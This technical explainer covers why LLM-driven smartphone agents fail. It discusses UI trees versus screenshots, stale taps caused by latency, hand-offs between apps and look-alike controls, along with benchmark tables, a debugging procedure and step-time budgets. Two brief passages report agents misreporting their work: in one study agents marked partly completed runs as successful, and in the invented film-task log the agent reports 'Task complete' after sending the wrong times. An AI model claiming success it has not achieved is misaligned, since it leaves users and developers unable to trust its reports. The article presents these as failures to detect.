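# Why AI agents fail at operating phones: slow responses, moves between apps and look-alike controls

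## How a phone agent works and where it can fail

A phone agent uses a language model to operate a smartphone's apps by tapping, typing and scrolling on the screen. Research papers usually call it a mobile GUI (graphical user interface) agent. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent works through the apps the task needs until it finishes or gives up.

Phone automation is older than language models. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces it through software-testing scripts, tools that replay recorded taps, and rule-based features such as Apple's Shortcuts. These all follow steps set in advance, so an app update that moves one button can break them. A phone agent chooses its steps from what is currently on the screen, so it can at least attempt an unfamiliar app. Unlike a chatbot, it also acts; in the survey's example,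 a chatbot recommends coffee beans while a phone agent orders the latte.

Phone agents work through the screen because most apps give outside software no other way to operate them. But those screens suit human eyes and reaction times, which an agent doesn't have.

### One task, step by step

*UIAnchor* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that nearly every phone agent runs to carry out an instruction I, such as "find tonight's film times and message them to a friend". Given I and the current screen Sₜ, the agent parses the screen into elements it could act on, plans an action Aₜ and executes it. The phone then shows a new screen, Sₜ₊₁, and the loop starts again. One pass through the loop is a step. The step time is how many seconds a step takes, including the model's computation, the network and the phone's response.

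The film task takes the agent about ten steps, though a person would do it almost without thinking. The first screenshot shows the home screen. The agent recognises a grid of icons, decides that it needs the cinema app first, and opens it. The next screenshot shows the app's front page, so the agent taps "Tonight". It takes a screenshot of the listing, scrolls, takes another and finds two showings, at 19:40 and 21:15. Then it opens the messaging app, finds the friend, taps the text field, types the times and taps send. A last screenshot confirms that the message appears in the conversation.

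A phone agent chooses from a small set of actions. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, by Alibaba's MAI-UI Team (2026), lists these for phone screens: clicking, double-clicking, long-pressing, typing, opening an app, dragging, pressing a system button such as "back", and waiting. The agent can also ask the user a question, or end the task and report success or failure.

In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count memory as a separate component of the agent, alongside perception, planning and action. An agent that looks up film times and then opens a messaging app to send them can no longer see the times on the screen, so it has to rely on whatever record it has kept.

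### Two ways of reading a screen

An agent can read the UI tree, which is the phone's structured text list of what is on screen. Each entry describes one component, with its type, its text and usually the rectangle it occupies. To tap "Buy tickets", the agent looks up the button's rectangle and taps inside it, without having to interpret an image of the screen. However, the tree contains only what the app's developer put there. An icon without a label may appear as just "button", and a seat map that the app draws as a single picture may not appear at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that the tree also includes hidden and off-screen elements, so it could list tomorrow's showings while the screen displays tonight's.

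The agent can instead work from a screenshot, which preserves layout, colour and icons as the user sees them and is available even when the tree is empty. But a screenshot gives less precise positions. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a vision model parse 14 phone screens and compared the results with the true layouts. The model found 51.7% of the elements, and its tap point fell inside the right element for only 26.4%. Text recognition on the phone raised these figures to 63.7% and 32.0%. Only four of the 14 were ordinary native screens, so the results reflect mostly harder cases. Because of this imprecision, Ying and colleagues take positions from the tree wherever it is usable and use the screenshot elsewhere.

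Grounding means turning a description such as "the send button" into a particular element or position on the screen. Models trained for it now do very well on still images. The MAI-UI Team's Qwen-UI-Agent, for example, reaches 97.5% on the standard test, ScreenSpot-V2. Grounding is harder on a live phone because the screen changes between captures and the next target depends on what the previous tap did.

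Zhang and colleagues tested how the choice of input affects success on 75 everyday tasks in 25 apps, using two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini. Adding screenshots to the tree raised success only marginally. Using screenshots also means sending pictures of private messages to a remote model. Even so, the top agents currently on the AndroidWorld leaderboard all use screenshots, some with the tree and some without.

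### How a tap reaches the phone

Most research agents run on a separate computer and control the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a developers' tool that sends commands to the phone and returns screen contents. Like Coati, an agent can instead run on the phone as an ordinary app and use Android's accessibility service, which lets an app read the UI tree and perform taps with the user's permission.

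The route seems to make little difference to how often tasks succeed. When Ying and colleagues ran Artemis, an open-source agent from Google, it completed 77.6% of the AndroidWorld tasks through the accessibility service alone and 76.5% with the bridge allowed. But relying on the bridge greatly limits who can use the agent, since few people will tether their phone to a computer for everyday tasks. With either route, when Android reports that a tap went through, it means only that the system accepted the tap. The agent can tell whether the app did what it intended only from the next capture.

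### General-purpose and GUI-specialised models

A phone agent can run on a general-purpose vision-and-language model, such as GPT or Claude, or on a GUI-specialised model, which is often much smaller and trained mainly to operate screens. *MobiFlow* (2026), a benchmark from Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 240 tasks in 20 third-party apps, tested both kinds. UI-TARS-1.5, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, completed 60.4% of the basic tasks and took 1.75 seconds to produce an action. GPT-5 completed 49.7% and took 55 seconds, but it did better when the instructions prescribed particular steps or when the agent had to recover from a mistake.

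The timings aren't directly comparable, because the specialised models ran on dedicated processors, whereas the general-purpose ones answered over the internet and relied on a separate program to mark the elements on screen. A specialised model can still be slow. GUI-Owl, which also has 8 billion parameters, took 20 seconds per action because it calls its model several times for each one.

These models date from 2025, and general-purpose models have changed since. MobileWorld, another benchmark of phone tasks, at first tested general-purpose models only with a separate grounding model. By the time of its follow-up, *MobileWorld Update Can Frontier Models Really Control Your Phone*, many had grounding built in and could work alone.

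### Three ways for the film task to go wrong

Suppose the agent takes a screenshot of the cinema listing with the 21:15 showing in the fourth row. While the model is deciding to tap that row, an advert loads at the top of the app and pushes every row down by one. The tap lands at the old position and opens a different film. The time between the screenshot and the moment the app receives the tap is called the look-to-tap gap. This tap is a stale action because it was right for the screen the agent saw but wrong for the screen it landed on. The list has far more time to move when an action takes 55 seconds than when it takes 1.75. According to Zhou and colleagues, an agent that doesn't check the outcome of its taps tends to continue from a page it has misunderstood, and each further action takes it further off course.

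Suppose every tap lands. The agent has read 19:40 and 21:15 and switches to the messaging app. This switch is a hand-off, where work, and usually information, passes from one app to another. If the agent's notes from the cinema app contain only "found the showtimes" and not the times themselves, the model must go back for them or fill in something plausible. A message that gives the time as 19:30 looks normal, so the final screenshot won't reveal the mistake.

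The remaining problem is look-alike controls. Messaging apps place several small icons close together beside the text field, and the arrow that sends a message can closely resemble the one that forwards it. Zhou and colleagues single out controls like these, which are a few millimetres wide, look similar and have no text. The tree may list both arrows as unlabelled buttons, and each may cover only a few dozen pixels in the screenshot. Text labels can cause the same problem, as when two contacts are both called Alex. If the agent picks the wrong control, the app carries out that control's function and shows no error message.

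In both a stale tap and a look-alike mistake, the agent presses the wrong control, so the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. They need largely different remedies, because a model that always identifies the right button will still miss it if the button has moved.

### Where phone agents stand in late 2026

Phone agents are now a consumer product, within limits. Google's assistant Gemini can open an app on a virtual screen, tap through it and stop just before checkout so that the user can confirm. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the feature started in March 2026 with six apps for rides, food and coffee, on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and later on Google's Pixel 10. In July, Google announced support for more than 40 apps. By November, the list of supported apps had 114 in the stable version of Android 17 and another 20 in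 a test version. Gemini will not automate an app that is missing from the list. In India, for example, it works with Zomato and Blinkit but not with their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. Microsoft Word and Outlook are on the list, but Gemini can't yet operate them.

Samsung's Galaxy phones run the same Google agent, as Shaik (2026) describes in *Gemini's AI task automation will work with dozens of apps*. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had it handle groceries, food orders and rides, and found the experience futuristic but not perfect. In China, ByteDance gave its Doubao assistant privileged access to the screen on a prototype phone from ZTE's Nubia brand, but had to scale the assistant back after widely used apps restricted it, as Zhang and colleagues recount.

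Research scores look better than that. Researchers usually test agents on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated phone, and measure the success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes as specified. In October 2026 the top seven entries on its leaderboard scored between 97.4% and 100%, compared with a human reference score of 80%. But scores depend heavily on the set-up. FinalRun has a published score of 76.7% with GPT-5. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, got 68.3% with Gemini Flash 3.0 on 104 of the tasks, and Ying and colleagues got about 59% with Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 116. The choice of model probably explains some of that spread, but Coati averaged 86.5% over three trials with the same model that Ying and colleagues used.

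*MobileWorld*, a benchmark by Kong, Zhang and colleagues, leaves agents more room to improve than AndroidWorld does. Its 201 tasks take 27.8 steps on average, compared with 14.3 in AndroidWorld, and 62.2% of them involve more than one app, compared with 9.5%. Developers mostly report scores on the 117 tasks that an agent must complete through the screen alone. The table shows those scores alongside results from MobileWorld-Real, the MAI-UI Team's own test of 409 tasks on physical phones with live Chinese apps. The scores for UI-Venus-2 and Kimi-K3 come from *Trace2World* (2026), and the rest come from the MAI-UI Team's report of July 2026.

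| Model | Type | MobileWorld, screen-only tasks (%) | MobileWorld-Real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | GUI-specialised | 82.1 | 92.2 |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | GUI-specialised | 76.1 | – |
| Kimi-K3 | general-purpose | 74.4 | – |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | general-purpose | 73.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general-purpose | 70.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | general-purpose | 67.5 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general-purpose | 58.1 | 86.2 |
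| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | GUI-specialised | 43.9 | 32.4 |

### Why a high test score may not carry over

AndroidWorld runs on an emulator and checks whether the agent succeeded by inspecting the state of the device, for instance whether the new calendar entry exists. Commercial apps seldom allow this, so test designers choose apps that do, such as open-source note editors and calendars. *MobiFlow* notes that AndroidWorld's apps are often designed quite differently from mainstream ones. The emulator also starts every task from a clean, known state, while on a real phone the agent has to handle pop-ups, expired logins, permission requests, CAPTCHAs and feeds that change between visits. An agent can score 100% on AndroidWorld without handling much of this.

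GUI-Owl-1.5-32B completes about 66% of AndroidWorld in Lim and colleagues' runs, but only 32.4% of MobileWorld-Real. The strongest models, however, score higher on physical phones than on MobileWorld, whose tasks are long and mostly cross between apps, so the table doesn't show that scores generally drop on physical phones. The models' ranking does change. Gemini 3.1 Pro trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 12 points on MobileWorld but beats it on physical phones.

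The real-phone figures somewhat overstate how well the agents work. The MAI-UI Team excludes runs stopped by a CAPTCHA, an expired login or a network failure from the success rate, counting them as environment errors, although the user still wouldn't get the film times. The team also trained Qwen-UI-Agent on its own fleet of more than 100 physical phones, which probably helps on a test that uses the same set-up, even though the test tasks were kept out of training. *MobiFlow* says commercial deployment typically requires a success rate above 95%. Qwen-UI-Agent exceeds that rate on *AndroidDaily* (2026), a test of common tasks in closed-source apps, but not on MobileWorld-Real.

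## Working out why a run failed

A success rate shows how often a phone agent fails, but to fix the agent, a developer needs to know what went wrong first. The last screen of a run often doesn't show that. *ProBench*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of buying the cheapest wireless mouse. An agent that forgets to sort by price and picks a mouse at random still ends on a purchase page for a mouse, just as a correct run would.

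The step where a run visibly breaks down may only be the consequence of an earlier mistake. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing the original mistake helps an agent that operates desktop computers. They restarted 144 failed runs, each just before the step that human annotators had identified as the cause. The agent completed 13.9% of the tasks when given only the run's history, and 31.9% when also given the annotators' diagnosis and correction. The prompts also differed in format, so the diagnosis may not account for the whole gain.

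### What to record

A useful log holds these items for every step:

- the screenshot at decision time, with the time of capture
- the UI tree from the same moment
- the target the agent chose, both in words and as coordinates
- the screen at the moment the action landed
- the result, meaning whatever Android returned and the next capture after the screen settled

It's easy to leave out the screen as it was at the moment an action landed. *CUADebug*, for example, uses one screenshot from before each action and one from after it. A continuous screen recording with timestamps captures what happens in between and adds little delay. It also helps to store the coordinates both as the model gave them and as the phone received them, because some models work on a resized image, and a scaling bug looks the same as a model choosing the wrong spot.

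The agent's own notes also belong in the log, but only as evidence of what the agent took to be true. In Zhang and colleagues' study of text and screenshots as input, the agent sometimes marked a run as successful when it had finished only part of the task, so the researchers checked every outcome by hand.

### Five questions about each step

The questions go in this order because a "no" usually explains why that step failed. For example, if the right control wasn't among the agent's options, there is little point in asking whether it chose well.

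1. Was the control available to the agent? Look for it in what the agent actually received, which for some agents is only the UI tree. The necessary gesture has to be available too. An agent that can tap but not long-press can't open a menu that appears only on a long press.

2. Was it the right one? First compare the chosen target with the instruction, then check that the tap point falls inside the target's rectangle. An agent can choose the wrong control, or choose the right one and miss it. In *ProBench*, Claude 4 Sonnet correctly decided to tap the search bar on Airbnb's front page but gave the wrong coordinates, and it failed every Airbnb task as a result.

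3. Was it still there? Compare the target's position at decision time with its position when the tap landed. If the log has no landing screen, there is an indirect test. When the tap point lies inside the right rectangle in the earlier tree and the wrong page opens anyway, the screen probably moved.

4. Did the action take effect? The next capture should show the change. An unchanged screen doesn't prove failure, though. Zhou and colleagues show an agent adding a song to a playlist, where the captures before and after look identical because the confirmation came and went between them.

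5. Did the agent notice? Compare its next move with the screen in front of it. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL-72B searching for New York apartments with three bedrooms. It applied the filter successfully, failed to recognise this, and went on tapping the filter button until the test stopped it. A smaller model, UI-R1-E-3B, scored zero on the whole benchmark because it never signalled that it had finished, even when it had done the task correctly.

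### Finding the step where it began

The annotators in *CUADebug* work backwards from the final failure to the earliest step that introduces a new mistake, skipping steps that only carry forward an earlier one. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) sets similar rules for a language model that traces errors. If the agent repeats a bad strategy, the model must attribute the error to the step that introduced the strategy. An error also counts as critical only if the run could have succeeded without it.

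That last condition rules out mistakes the agent corrected. *V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows its agent trying to check a file's properties. The agent taps the file, which opens it, then goes back and long-presses it instead. If that run had later failed for another reason, the detour would matter only if it had used up steps the agent needed.

People can apply such rules fairly consistently. Two annotators, working separately on 204 failed desktop runs, picked the same step in 85.8% of them and the same broad type of error in 94.6%. Models did much worse, and on the largest group of runs the best one found the annotators' step only 29.2% of the time. Those models date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. On phones, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* that two model judges named different main causes for the same failed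 runs. A model's diagnosis is therefore a reasonable hint about where to look, but a person should confirm it before anyone redesigns the agent around it.

### One log, traced to a verdict

In the film task from earlier, the user wants tonight's times for a film called *Harbour* sent to a friend, Alex. The correct times are 19:40 and 21:15, but Alex receives 18:10 and 20:50, and the agent reports success. The table shows an invented log of the steps that matter, with heights in pixels from the top of the screen. It leaves out the steps that open the two apps and the conversation, which all worked.

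| Step | Screen at decision time | Action | Screen when it landed | Result | Agent's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cinema app's front page | Tap "Tonight" | Unchanged | Tonight's listing opens | "Listing open" |
| 3 | Listing, with *Harbour* at 1,250 | Tap the *Harbour* row at 1,250 | New advert on top; *Harbour* at 1,410, *Lantern* at 1,250 | *Lantern* page opens | "Opened the film's page" |
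| 4 | *Lantern* page, showing 18:10 and 20:50 | Scroll down | Unchanged | No further showings | "Showings at 18:10 and 20:50" |
| 7 | Conversation with Alex | Type the two times | Unchanged | Text appears | "Typed the times" |
| 8 | Conversation, text in the field | Tap send | Unchanged | Message appears | "Task complete" |

The wrong times first reach the friend at step 8, but the error happened before step 4 began. The message at step 7 matches the note from step 4, which rules out the obvious cause, a faulty hand-off between the apps. The note also matches the screenshot from step 4, but that screenshot shows the wrong page, the one for *Lantern*.

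The first cause of the failure was a stale action at step 3. The *Harbour* row was the right target, the agent could reach it because it was in the UI tree, and the tap point was inside its rectangle. But before the tap landed, an advert pushed the list down by one row, so the tap opened the film above *Harbour*. There was no earlier mistake, since step 2 had opened the correct listing.

The agent failed again at step 4, when it didn't notice the wrong title. The published rules could disagree about which failure to blame. The *CUADebug* procedure leads to step 3. *TRAJDEBUG* gives priority to the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly and didn't. That is arguably step 4, since at step 3 the agent made the best choice its screenshot allowed. It makes sense for a developer to record both failures, because they need different repairs. A position check just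 before the tap would have prevented the error, and a title check afterwards would have caught it.

A reviewer who hadn't seen the landing screen could easily have put this run down to poor grounding, and one without the screenshots might have called it a memory failure. Published counts of why agents fail may also depend on what evidence the reviewers had.

### What stopped the agents in DailyDroid

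Zhang and colleagues compared text and screenshots using DailyDroid, a benchmark with three tasks for each of 25 apps, including Gmail, Spotify, Reddit and Instagram. The easiest are tasks such as setting an alarm for 6:30. The hardest include creating a Spotify playlist, adding two songs and then playing a third. GPT-4o and o4-mini each attempted all 75 tasks twice, once with the UI tree alone and once with the tree plus a screenshot, for a total of 300 runs. Each run could last at most ten steps.

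GPT-4o completed 20 tasks with text alone and 24 with screenshots, while o4-mini completed 22 and 25. These success rates of 27% to 33% are mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. Successful runs took 142 to 220 seconds on average, depending on the set-up. Adding screenshots made them about 25 times as expensive and produced seven more successes in 150 attempts. That difference could be partly luck, since each set-up had one try per task.

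The causes of failure are of more lasting interest. The table totals the failures across all four set-ups, using counts from the paper's failure table. The figures in the paper's text sometimes differ.

| Cause of failure | Runs halted early | Runs that failed later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen elements not retrieved | 96 | 8 | 104 |
| Elements retrieved, but the needed one not identified | 15 | 11 | 26 |
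| Confusing app design | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Right action, but the agent couldn't carry it out | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Model chose the wrong action | – | 27 | 27 |
| Model missed a mistake or the end of the task | – | 7 | 7 |
| Step limit reached | – | 11 | 11 |
| Impossible or ambiguous task | – | 4 | 4 |
| All failures | 124 | 85 | 209 |

In 31% to 33% of runs, depending on the set-up, the agent made no progress because it never received a usable list of what was on the screen. These runs fail at the first of the five questions. The 96 failures probably come from much the same two dozen tasks failing each time, since the count was 25 in both GPT-4o set-ups and 23 in both o4-mini set-ups.

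Screenshots didn't reduce these failures at all, because of how the agent framework worked. Zhang and colleagues added the screenshots to AutoTask, an open-source framework that converts the UI tree into simplified HTML by fixed rules and lets the model act only on elements in that HTML. A model could now see a button and work out that it should press it, but it still couldn't press the button if the HTML didn't include it. AutoTask also offered only clicking, editing text and scrolling, which explains some of the actions the agent couldn't carry out. An agent that taps by coordinates wouldn't have got stuck in the same way, though it might have missed the button.

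The missing elements also depend on the emulator, a Pixel XL running Android 11, which dates from 2020. The researchers had first tried a newer emulator, a Pixel 8 Pro, but went back to the older one because the accessibility service on the newer one failed to return detailed trees for most system apps. The figure of one in three therefore applies to this combination of emulator, framework and apps, not to Android phones in general.

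The way runs ended also affects the share of failures attributed to each cause. A human examiner halted runs judged to be hopelessly blocked, usually within four or five steps. This saved time, but it kept the model from reaching later steps where it might have made its own mistakes. The examiner halted 124 runs, and the agents completed 91 of the other 176, or 52%. Wrong choices by the model explain 13% of all failures but 32% of those in runs that weren't halted. Halting may also have cut off some recoveries, since o4-mini sometimes got around a missing control by going through the system settings or switching the input mode.

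The ten-step limit stopped o4-mini ten times and GPT-4o once, because o4-mini went back to correct its mistakes more often and each correction used up steps. Some of those runs might have succeeded with a higher limit.

### Other studies, other main causes

Zhou and colleagues studied two compact models, Qwen3-VL-4B and GUI-Owl-7B, on AndroidWorld and on their own tasks in 32 apps. They attributed 59.3% of failures to perceiving the screen wrongly or acting in the wrong place, and 40.7% to planning and coordination. The smallest sample that exactly fits their detailed percentages is 54 failures. The first group would then include 17 failures involving elements, 9 involving clicks and 6 involving actions. The second would include 15 planning failures, 4 failures involving the app and 3 runs that exceeded the step limit.

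If the sample really was that small, sampling error alone means the first group's true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 71%. The grouping is also debatable. If the six "action" errors belong with planning, perception falls to 48% and is no longer the majority. Zhou and colleagues also warn that larger models may fail differently.

V-Droid, the agent from the file example, reads only the UI tree. It lists the possible actions on each screen and has a small language model score them. Dai and colleagues went through its failures by hand, along with those of an older agent called MobileGPT, on more than 300 tasks from three benchmarks. They sort them into four categories:

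- Hallucinated decisions: the agent has accurate memory and a full view of the screen but still acts wrongly. V-Droid, for example, taps a file it should share, which opens it, when a long press would have revealed the share button.
- Inaccurate memory: the agent's record of what has happened is wrong and leads it astray.
- Incomplete actions: the task needs a kind of action that the agent doesn't have.
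- Modality limitations: the task needs vision, and the agent reads only text.

Hallucinated decisions make up a large part of V-Droid's failures. They are especially common on MobileAgentBench, where the tasks require little perception or memory, so the agent has few other ways to fail.

DailyDroid thus points to access to the screen as a cause of failure, Zhou and colleagues to perception, and Dai and colleagues to decisions. These findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. A model that works from screenshots doesn't need a UI tree, but it can overlook a small icon. V-Droid relies on the UI tree, so it can fail when the tree is missing. The apps also differ. DailyDroid uses commercial apps such as Instagram, some of which expose little to the accessibility service, while MobileAgentBench uses ten open-source apps.

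The kind of request can change the result just as much. *ElderBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks for older adults, whose requests can be vague or indirect. Of 63 failures by the agent AutoGLM, 36 came from misunderstanding the request or trying something the agent or app couldn't do. Only two came from misreading the screen or misplacing an action. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) examined three strong agents' failures on tasks with prices and quantities in the shopping app JD, and found one misreading in 1,287 steps. The agents read the numbers correctly but reasoned wrongly about them. This suggests that as models improve, fewer failures come from misreading the screen, at least when the screen is mostly text and numbers.

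Stopping and labelling rules account for some of the rest. *ProBench* allows 15 steps and ends a run after five identical actions in a row. In 90% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on that benchmark, the agent never declared the task complete, and about half of those runs ended because it was repeating itself. DailyDroid might have recorded such a repetitive run as a blocked screen or a step-limit failure, depending on when the examiner stepped in. *MobileWeave* (2026) gives each failed run one label, using a fixed order to choose when several apply. That order is a reporting convention, so the label isn't necessarily the first cause.

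None of the three main studies has a separate category for stale taps. The run that sent Alex the wrong film times would fall under execution, clicks or hallucinated decisions, and the totals would not show that the agent had been too slow. Yet *AndroidDaily* found that delay limits even the strongest models. A developer who wants to know how many failures slowness causes has to count stale taps separately, which requires a log that includes the screen each tap landed on.

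## Setting a time budget for a step and for a task

Timestamps in the log also show where an agent's time goes. A step has six parts: capturing the screen, uploading it if the model runs elsewhere, reading the input, generating an answer, carrying out the action, and waiting for the screen to settle. An agent normally can't start a step until it has seen the result of the last one, so these times add up over the task. Only the parts between the capture and the tap widen the look-to-tap gap, so a long wait for the screen to settle slows the agent without making its taps stale.

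### Where the seconds go

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can read many at once but generates its answer one at a time. Dong and Jiang (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, measured both speeds on a phone's neural processor, a chip for running AI models. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the phone read 1,473 tokens per second and generated 17.9, so generating one token took as long as reading 82. One agent they tested read about 4,000 tokens per step and generated about 320. At those speeds, reading would take 2.7 seconds and generating 17.8. The agent actually needed 24.2 seconds, probably because the chip slows down when it has to reserve room for longer inputs.

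*PastForward* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports times for complete steps, with a small model running on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra and with larger models running on a server. *UI-Mate* (2026) breaks down the time for a desktop agent that uses a server tuned for speed. In the table, "everything else" is the time left after reading and generating, mostly spent on acting and settling.

| Set-up | Reading (s) | Generating (s) | Everything else (s) | Whole step (s) |
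|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B on the Galaxy phone | 2.6 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B on a server | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B on a server | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| UI-Mate 27B, desktop | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Generating takes more than half of the step's time on the phone. Reading and generating together take 77% of the step on the phone and between 42% and 63% in the three server set-ups. A faster model can't shorten the rest of the step. The UI-Mate agent spends five times as long reading as generating, so shorter answers would hardly speed it up. A developer has to measure each part before deciding which one to shorten.

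Capturing and uploading a screenshot usually takes little time. In one of the two desktop test environments that *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed, capture took about 0.3 seconds and transfer another 0.2. A phone on a weak mobile connection could need longer. The same study found that both environments pause for two seconds after every action, which accounts for most of the delay outside the model.

According to *WaitLens* (2026), the Chinese delivery company Meituan had its app-testing agents wait a fixed 20 seconds after each action because loading times ranged from under a second to tens of seconds. Over 25 steps, that comes to more than eight minutes of waiting.

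### Step time against success on AndroidDaily

*AndroidDaily* shows how step time relates to success in commercial apps. Its 350 tasks cover 94 closed-source Android apps, chosen by download rankings and usage figures. In 173 tasks the agent finds or compares information, in 99 it creates or sends something, and in 78 it carries out an operation such as a booking. Twelve models attempted each task once on real phones, with limits of 60 steps and 40 minutes. A person watched the runs but stepped in only for problems such as the screen switching off, and an automatic judge decided whether each run succeeded.

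The table also shows how long 25 steps would take at each model's average speed. "Conditions" are a task's requirements, such as a price limit.

| Model | Step time (s) | 25 steps (min) | Success, all tasks (%) | Up to 2 conditions (%) | 3 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.7 | 6.1 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0 | 12.5 | 58.6 | 74.2 | 50.0 |
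| Seed1.8 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 46.3 | 58.9 | 39.4 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 9.7 | 4.0 | 45.4 | 55.6 | 39.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 19.7 | 8.2 | 33.1 | 43.5 | 27.4 |
| **GUI-specialised** | | | | | |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 42.3 | 54.0 | 35.8 |
| Step-GUI-30A3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 29.7 | 41.9 | 23.0 |
| Step-GUI-8B | 3.3 | 1.4 | 29.1 | 42.7 | 21.7 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 4.0 | 1.7 | 22.9 | 31.5 | 18.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 25.6 | 10.7 | 21.6 | 33.6 | 15.1 |
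| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 10.6 | 4.4 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 13.3 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 2.6 | 1.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 6.6 |

The success rates are dated, as Qwen-UI-Agent has since scored above 95%. The step times probably leave out most of the time the phone needs to act and settle, because they reflect the round trip to the provider for commercial models and the model's computing time on a server for the others.

### Why slower was often better

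Gemini 3 Flash takes nearly twice as long per step as Seed1.8 and completes 16 percentage points more of the tasks. *AndroidDaily* attributes this to deeper reasoning. The stronger general-purpose models use the extra time to keep track of conditions, coordinate between apps and plan how to recover from mistakes. The logs support the point about recovery in particular, because these models more often backtracked or made a new plan when a pop-up or slow page disrupted a run.

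The specialised models tended to continue with a wrong approach or repeat the same few actions, and extra time doesn't help an agent stuck in a loop. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B takes more than three times as long per step as UI-TARS-1.5 and succeeds half as often. Larger versions also improved little, by 0.6 points for Step-GUI and 2.6 for GUI-Owl. *AndroidDaily* attributes this to too few examples of error recovery in specialised training.

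But across the five general-purpose models, step time and success are only weakly correlated, at about 0.25. GLM-4.6V, for example, is slower than Gemini 3 Flash but has the lowest score of the five. The models also differ in much more than how long they reason.

Dai and colleagues ran a fairer test on AndroidWorld, comparing the same models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's success rate from 39.2% to 41.3% and its decision time from 5.7 to 6.7 seconds. UI-TARS-7B's success rate rose from 29.3% to 33.2%, but its decisions took 10.6 seconds instead of about one. These gains amount to two to five tasks out of 116, so a developer shouldn't assume that longer reasoning is worth the wait. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's answers were two-thirds shorter but arrived only a second sooner, which suggests that much of its delay came from something other than generating text,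 and Dai and colleagues suspect the network.

### From step time to task time

A 25-step task takes just over six minutes at 14.7 seconds per step and 50 seconds at 2 seconds per step. If acting and settling add another 2.5 seconds per step, as on the Galaxy phone, both totals grow by about a minute. That would more than double the faster agent's time, while the slower agent's user would barely notice it.

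*AndroidDaily* reports that slow models often ran into the 40-minute limit on long tasks, and attributes Gemini 3 Pro's scoring below Flash to this. The average step times alone can't account for these timeouts. Sixty steps at 30 seconds each take 30 minutes, so a run must average at least 40 seconds per step to reach 40 minutes within the step limit. Some runs may well have been that slow, for example because the history grew or the provider was busy, and the time the phone itself took would add to the total.

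Timeouts can't explain the whole drop on harder tasks either. When a task has three or more conditions, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate falls by 24 points, but Seed1.8's also falls by almost 20, even though Seed1.8 takes only eight minutes for 60 steps at its average speed.

A developer can set a budget by working backwards from how long users will wait. If they will wait two minutes for a 25-step task, each step gets 4.8 seconds. Acting and settling use about 2.5 seconds, which leaves about 2.3 for capture, upload and the model. None of the general-purpose models in the table comes close to that.

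A fast, weak agent is unlikely to make up for all its failures by trying again. Step-GUI-30A3 could make seven attempts in the time Gemini 3 Flash needs for one, and if each had an independent 29.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. In practice, the same tasks tend to fail repeatedly, the agent may not notice that it has failed, and a failed attempt can leave a wrong order behind.

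### Running the model on the phone

A model that runs on the phone needs no upload, keeps private screens on the device and works offline, but it isn't necessarily faster. In Park and colleagues' tests, the 2-billion-parameter model on the Galaxy took about 11 seconds per step and completed 19.4% of its AndroidWorld tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family took 5.5 seconds per step on a server and completed 42.9%. *MobileExplorer* (2026) reports tens of seconds per step for another 2-billion-parameter model running entirely on a device.

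Images are especially slow to process. Dong and Jiang found that processing a full-resolution screenshot took more than 80 seconds on their phone. Shrinking it to 512 by 512 pixels cut the time to a few seconds but removed details the model needed for accurate taps.

DroidPrefill works best when given only the UI tree. It lists the possible actions and labels each with a letter. As soon as the model has processed the input, the system checks which letter has the highest probability. If one option is clearly ahead, the agent acts at once. Otherwise, the model first writes a short note about what remains to be done. On a Xiaomi 17, with the emulated apps on a separate computer, the model took 5.2 seconds per step, compared with 34.8 seconds for an agent that used the same model but wrote out its reasoning. Success on AndroidWorld's easy tasks was 37.7%, up from 13.1% for the other agent. On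 the medium and hard tasks it rose only from 5.5% to 7.3%, so for now a model of this size suits short, simple jobs.

A small model's AndroidWorld score can also overstate how well it works in everyday apps. In one of Park and colleagues' server tests, MAI-UI-8B completed 56.6% of AndroidWorld tasks but only 9.7% of *AndroidDaily* tasks.

### Splitting the work between phone and cloud

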